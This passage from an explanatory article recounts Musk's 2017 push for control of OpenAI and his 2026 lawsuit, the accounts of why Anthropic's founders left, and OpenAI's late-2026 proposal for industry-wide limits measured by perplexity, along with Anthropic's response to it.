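After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman reported that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure, but the article gives the impression that Musk alone wanted to turn it into a business. The three men disagreed about who would run the company. On 11 August OpenAI's program beat the world's best players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk called it "the triggering event" for the next step. According to OpenAI, he then demanded a majority of the shares, absolute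 control and the post of chief executive. He told his co-founders that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

OpenAI was Musk's opponent in court when it published this account, but his own emails support much of it. On 13 September he wrote that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". He added that this would change quickly and that he expected to end up with about 25 percent of the influence on a board of sixteen. Two days later his wealth manager registered a company for the purpose.

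Brockman and Sutskever nearly accepted, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and although he said he didn't want such control, he had shown them in the negotiations that it was extremely important to him. They reminded him that he feared Hassabis could create "an AGI dictatorship", a fear they shared, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

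The email was probably more than a bargaining move. Three weeks earlier, Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, had noted that the pair's one non-negotiable demand was that nobody should have absolute control of AGI. The pair also admitted in the email that the prospect of financial return had been driving their decisions and was why they hadn't pressed Musk on control before. They would have had little reason to admit this if they were only bargaining.

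Musk answered nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said they could either leave and do something on their own or continue as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up.

In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher who had moved to Tesla, sent Musk a chart of papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Google had 83, and the best universities had 20 to 30 each. Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He then relayed Karpathy's suggestion that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and use the carmaker's revenue. According to OpenAI, the team didn't want to work at Tesla. The article merges this proposal with Musk's attempt to take control the previous autumn, but the proposal came after those earlier talks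 had failed.

Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018. In the article, a researcher tells him that his wish to move faster is reckless, and Musk calls the researcher a "jackass" and storms out. In OpenAI's milder account, Musk encourages the team to raise billions of dollars a year in the way it thinks best, and says he will pursue AI at Tesla. Both accounts could be accurate. That December, he said OpenAI had a "0%" chance of mattering next to Google unless it changed dramatically, and told it to raise billions per year immediately "or forget it". Microsoft invested its first billion dollars in OpenAI the following year.

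### The verdict

Musk's lawsuit could have produced a judgment on what the founders had promised each other. According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations were unconditional and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Their lead counsel, William Savitt, told the jurors that Musk had lost a power struggle and that his case was "sour grapes".

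The nine jurors heard three weeks of evidence and deliberated for less than two hours before returning their verdict on 18 May 2026 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). They decided only that Musk had sued too late, so nobody has ruled on whether Altman and Brockman broke a promise to him.

Musk called the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a "terrible activist Oakland judge" and insisted that the only open question was when, not whether, his co-founders had stolen the charity. He said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. No ruling appears to have been reported by early December 2026. If he wins there, it will probably be on the deadline, and another court would still have to decide whether he was right about OpenAI.

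## Why did Anthropic's founders leave OpenAI?

Musk took his money with him when he left in February 2018, and OpenAI urgently needed more. Altman ran into Nadella at a conference in Sun Valley, Idaho. Altman already knew Kevin Scott, Microsoft's technology chief. Hoffman, who sat on OpenAI's board, had sold LinkedIn to Microsoft. Nadella told Scott to get a deal done, and it closed in 2019.

A nonprofit cannot sell shares, so OpenAI formed a for-profit company under the nonprofit. Microsoft invested $1 billion, about 26 times Musk's $38 million, and gained a new way to build AI into its cloud computing service.

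Metz and colleagues write that Amodei was unhappy because he thought the deal was taking OpenAI in a very commercial direction. They write that he and his colleagues feared a corporate partner would put business before safety, as DeepMind's founders had feared Google would. They also report, citing five unnamed people, that Amodei and other researchers went to the board to try to push Altman out, and left after they failed.

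Aldous, Anthropic's spokeswoman, said in the same article that Anthropic's co-founders made "no attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI". In her account, they decided for themselves to start a company, told OpenAI's leaders, and spent several weeks negotiating an exit "on mutually agreeable terms". Her statement did not mention Microsoft or commerce.

### What Amodei has said since

Amodei denied the claim about Microsoft in November 2024, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him why he had left. "People say we left because we didn't like the deal with Microsoft," he said, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. "False." He conceded that there had been "a lot of questions about exactly how we do the deal". He also said it was "not true" that he disliked commercialisation. His team had built GPT-3, which OpenAI went on to sell, and he had been involved in selling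 it. He objected to how OpenAI went about commercialisation, and wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting".

This is closer to the article than "False" suggests. Someone who keeps questioning a deal's terms can easily sound to colleagues as if he dislikes the deal. By 2024 Amodei also had a reason to play down any distaste for commerce, because he ran a company that sold its own models.

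In June 2026 Amodei put more weight on trust. He told Emily Chang of Bloomberg, in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety, but "that alone is not sufficient to leave", and that people at Anthropic disagree with him too. He said he could not work with "disturbing patterns of behavior, dishonesty", or with people whose values were not what they claimed. In another interview, covered by The Decoder, he said that although he led the GPT-3 project, people at the top made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and the release of models.

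Amodei's language has become harsher since 2024, when he said that you might think the other side dishonest, and "Maybe you're right, maybe you're not." The two companies had become bitter competitors by 2026, which may explain some of the change. But distrust was already part of his explanation in 2024, and he has never said that he left to slow AI down. NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Dario Amodei Explains Why He Left Sam Altman's OpenAI* reports that he told an Indian podcast that one of his reasons for leaving was his belief in scaling, the idea that models improve as they get bigger.

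### The Wall Street Journal's reconstruction

The most detailed account is by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin (2026) of The Wall Street Journal, reprinted in the Greek newspaper To Vima. They interviewed current and former employees of both companies and people close to the leaders, all unnamed. Hagey and Jin agree that Amodei and his co-founders left over safety, but add that personal wounds and struggles over power and credit also drove them out.

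Metz and colleagues place Amodei at the Rosewood hotel in 2015 "when OpenAI was born", which makes him sound like a founder. According to the Journal, however, Brockman tried and failed to recruit him for the founding team, and Amodei joined from Google in mid-2016. Both accounts can be right, because he could have gone to the dinner and turned down the job. Because he joined later, he arrived as an employee of Brockman and Sutskever's laboratory, which helps to explain the later fights about rank.

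The tension began in 2016, with an argument at the house Amodei shared in San Francisco. Brockman wanted AI's makers to tell the whole American public what was coming, while Amodei thought they should tell the government first. Trouble inside the laboratory began in 2017, when Musk asked Brockman and Sutskever for a spreadsheet of every employee and what each had contributed. OpenAI then dismissed between 10 and 20 percent of its staff of 60. Amodei watched colleagues lose their jobs one by one, including a future co-founder of Anthropic, and thought it needlessly cruel.

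That autumn, an adviser Amodei had hired gave OpenAI's leaders a presentation on how the lab might coordinate the AI companies, and eventually bring them together with the US government, as a step towards an international regime for advanced AI. Brockman saw a way to raise money by selling AGI to governments. When Amodei asked which ones, Brockman named the nuclear powers on the United Nations Security Council, which include Russia and China, so as not to destabilise the world order. Amodei considered this tantamount to treason and thought about resigning.

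After Musk left, Altman and Amodei agreed that the staff had no faith in Brockman and Sutskever. Amodei said he would stay if Altman promised that the pair would not be in charge, and Altman promised. Amodei then learned from Brockman that Altman had privately told the two men they could fire him if they ever thought he was doing a bad job. This second promise gave them the last word, which Amodei had wanted to prevent, though it didn't strictly contradict the first, since people can have the power to fire a chief executive without running the company.

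The next fight was over language models. The researcher Alec Radford had laid the groundwork for OpenAI's GPT series, and Brockman wanted to join the work. Amodei, then research director, opposed any involvement by him. Amodei's sister Daniela, who led the project with Radford, offered to step down rather than let Brockman join. At a staff meeting, Amodei listed the reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford did not want to work with him, which mortified Radford. Altman and Brockman gave way.

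Hagey and Jin also describe grievances about credit. Amodei was annoyed that Brockman had discussed OpenAI's charter on a podcast when Amodei had contributed more to it, and angry to find out late that Brockman and Altman were going to meet Barack Obama. In November 2019 Altman told the board by email that Amodei would become vice-president of research, report directly to him, and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever. In return, Amodei had agreed "not to denigrate projects he doesn't believe in".

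A few months later Altman summoned the Amodeis to a meeting and accused them of plotting by urging colleagues to complain about him to the board. They denied it. Altman said he had heard it from another senior executive, so Daniela Amodei called her in, and the executive said she had no idea what he was talking about. Altman then denied having said it, and the Amodeis began shouting at him.

This scene may be the source of the accusation in the Times. People who heard Altman's side could sincerely have told reporters that the Amodeis had tried to get rid of him, because complaining to a board about a chief executive is easily confused in retelling with asking it to dismiss him. Anthropic's denial covers only an attempt at removal. Altman also had grounds to worry about what the board was hearing privately, since Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, the founder of a philanthropy that promoted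 effective altruism, was a director.

Other details in the Journal favour Anthropic's version. Hagey and Jin describe no request to the board to remove Altman, and most of a year passed between the shouting match and the departures. When the group was preparing to leave in late 2020, Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, which seems unlikely if Amodei had just tried to depose him. Daniela Amodei led the exit negotiations with the lawyers, which fits Aldous's account. These details don't rule out an earlier approach to the directors, and five sources are hard to dismiss, but the claim remains unproven on the public evidence.

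In his last weeks at OpenAI, Amodei wrote a long memo that divided AI companies into two types. Market companies, such as OpenAI, hoped to improve the world by selling useful products, eventually including AGI. Public-good companies would do safety research and address the dangers and opportunities of AGI. He thought the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Weeks later, he, his sister and nearly a dozen others had left.

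### Safety, commerce, trust, credit and power

| Explanation | Main evidence | How well it stands up |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Amodei's interviews and his memo | Amodei confirms the disagreements but says they were not enough to make him leave |
| Commerce | The account by Metz and colleagues | Amodei denies it, though he accepts that there were questions about the Microsoft deal |
| Trust | Amodei's interviews; Altman's promises of 2018 | Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all confirm the promise that the pair could remove him; the promise to Amodei rests on unnamed sources; Altman denies having deceived the later board |
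| Credit | Altman's email of November 2019 | The email is on record; the slights rest on unnamed sources |
| Power | Amodei's conditions for staying; the alleged approach to the board | Both rest on unnamed sources; Anthropic denies that anyone tried to remove Altman |

Of these reasons, commerce is the weakest on its own. The memo did not reject the market, and the Journal's reconstruction does not mention Microsoft. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, does cite the Microsoft deal, but as an example of Altman's lack of transparency. That fits what Amodei told Fridman and suggests the deal mattered because of how Altman handled it.

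Sutskever, who was not Amodei's ally, gave some support to the view that the founders left over trust. In a 2023 memo to OpenAI's board, he accused Altman of "undermining his execs, and pitting his execs against one another". He confirmed under oath in October 2025 that this had been his view, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. Amodei had insisted in 2018 that Sutskever should not be in charge, so the two had little reason to coordinate their stories. However, Sutskever was describing a later period, and he admitted that he had taken much of the material from Murati without checking it.

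When Altman came to his house, Amodei would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and he said he could not work with Brockman. Neither condition concerned Microsoft's terms or the release of models. They look like demands for power, but someone who cared only about safety might have made them too, because he would have had little reason to rely on a safety promise from someone he distrusted. DeepMind's founders had obtained such a promise from Google, but their ethics board met only once.

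The founders' motives are hard to separate. A chief executive who tells people what they want to hear is a nuisance in an ordinary company, but if the company is building something that might kill everyone, his honesty becomes a safety question because the staff depend on his word about when he will stop. Hao writes that Amodei saw Altman's habits as "alarming, immoral behavior that could jeopardize the fate of humanity". But anyone who believes he would be a safer guardian of AGI than his boss also has a moral reason to want more control, and he may be unable to tell that reason from the ordinary wish to run things. Brockman and Sutskever had raised the same worry about Musk in 2017.

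### A third competitor

Anthropic needed computing power as badly as OpenAI had, and it raised the money from similar sources. Metz and colleagues report that two years after its founding, Anthropic accepted $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion from Google, the company OpenAI's founders had set out to beat.

The founders had also advanced the technology before they left. Hao points out that several of the developments behind OpenAI's commercial success began as safety projects. These include scaling laws, which predict how models improve with size, and training models on human ratings of their answers.

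The two companies came close to reuniting in November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. They discussed a merger that could have put Amodei in charge, and Anthropic at first expressed "excitement", according to Drew, in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. Nothing came of it, and relations got worse. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei compared the lawsuit between Musk and Altman to the fight between Hitler and Stalin, and called OpenAI "mendacious" in a message to staff after it signed its Pentagon deal. Inside Anthropic, the marketing strategy was to present the company as the "healthy alternative". At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, when the other leaders joined hands on stage, Amodei and Altman touched elbows. (Amodei blamed the organisers.)

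By then Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, the company its founders had left. In June Chang put Anthropic's valuation at nearly a trillion dollars, above OpenAI's, and Amodei said it had also become the AI company with the most revenue. In the autumn it filed to go public. Fortune wrote on 1 November of a potential $2 trillion IPO, though experts it consulted saw two areas in which OpenAI could have an advantage.

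Amodei defends all this as a "race to the top". He told Fridman that a company that behaves well and succeeds changes its rivals' behaviour more than an employee could by arguing with his boss. He can point to some sacrifices. He told Chang that cutting off customers in China had lost Anthropic several hundred million dollars, and that withholding its Mythos model from the public because of the risk of cyberattacks had hurt it commercially. But Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) reported that he has also admitted the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. He puts the chance of civilisational collapse at 10 to 25 percent and argues that Anthropic lowers it more than it raises it.

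He also rejects the idea that nobody in the industry trusts anybody. He has known Hassabis for 15 years, and he buys computing power from Google and exchanges safety ideas with the company. He plans for the trustworthy companies to agree on standards, leaving the others little choice but to follow.

### The proposal for agreed limits

In late 2026 OpenAI, the company he had left because he didn't trust it, proposed standards of its own. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, with perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Eight days later Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on how far AI may surpass people, and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can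 get*). They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future, and they thought every leading laboratory should make the same commitment (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of text. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments, so lower is better. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. OpenAI measures the loss on private code that it keeps out of training, and only after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns by predicting text. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and that models began solving open problems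 in mathematics at about 0.76. If the logarithm is the natural one, those losses are perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. Under Pachocki's plan, no laboratory would cross a first limit until its monitoring of AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on 4 December in a post called *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate, but criticised the measure. Each company tests on its own code, so their scores are not comparable. A limit on pretraining would also encourage laboratories to do more reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for high-scoring outputs. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path".

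His best evidence is a comparison of two of OpenAI's own models, GPT-4o and o1. They have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The whole difference arose after pretraining, so Pachocki's measure would not capture it. Amodei had said in June that Kaplan's company was "very far ahead" on model quality, so it may have had more to lose from a cap, but that doesn't weaken the comparison.

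Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". In their essay, they named no outside body to verify the limits, and Pachocki named none in his. Anthropic would therefore have to accept OpenAI's own scores, calculated on code nobody else can see. Kaplan raised the possibility in his post of placing outside evaluators inside the laboratories, which would let the two companies check a limit without trusting each other.
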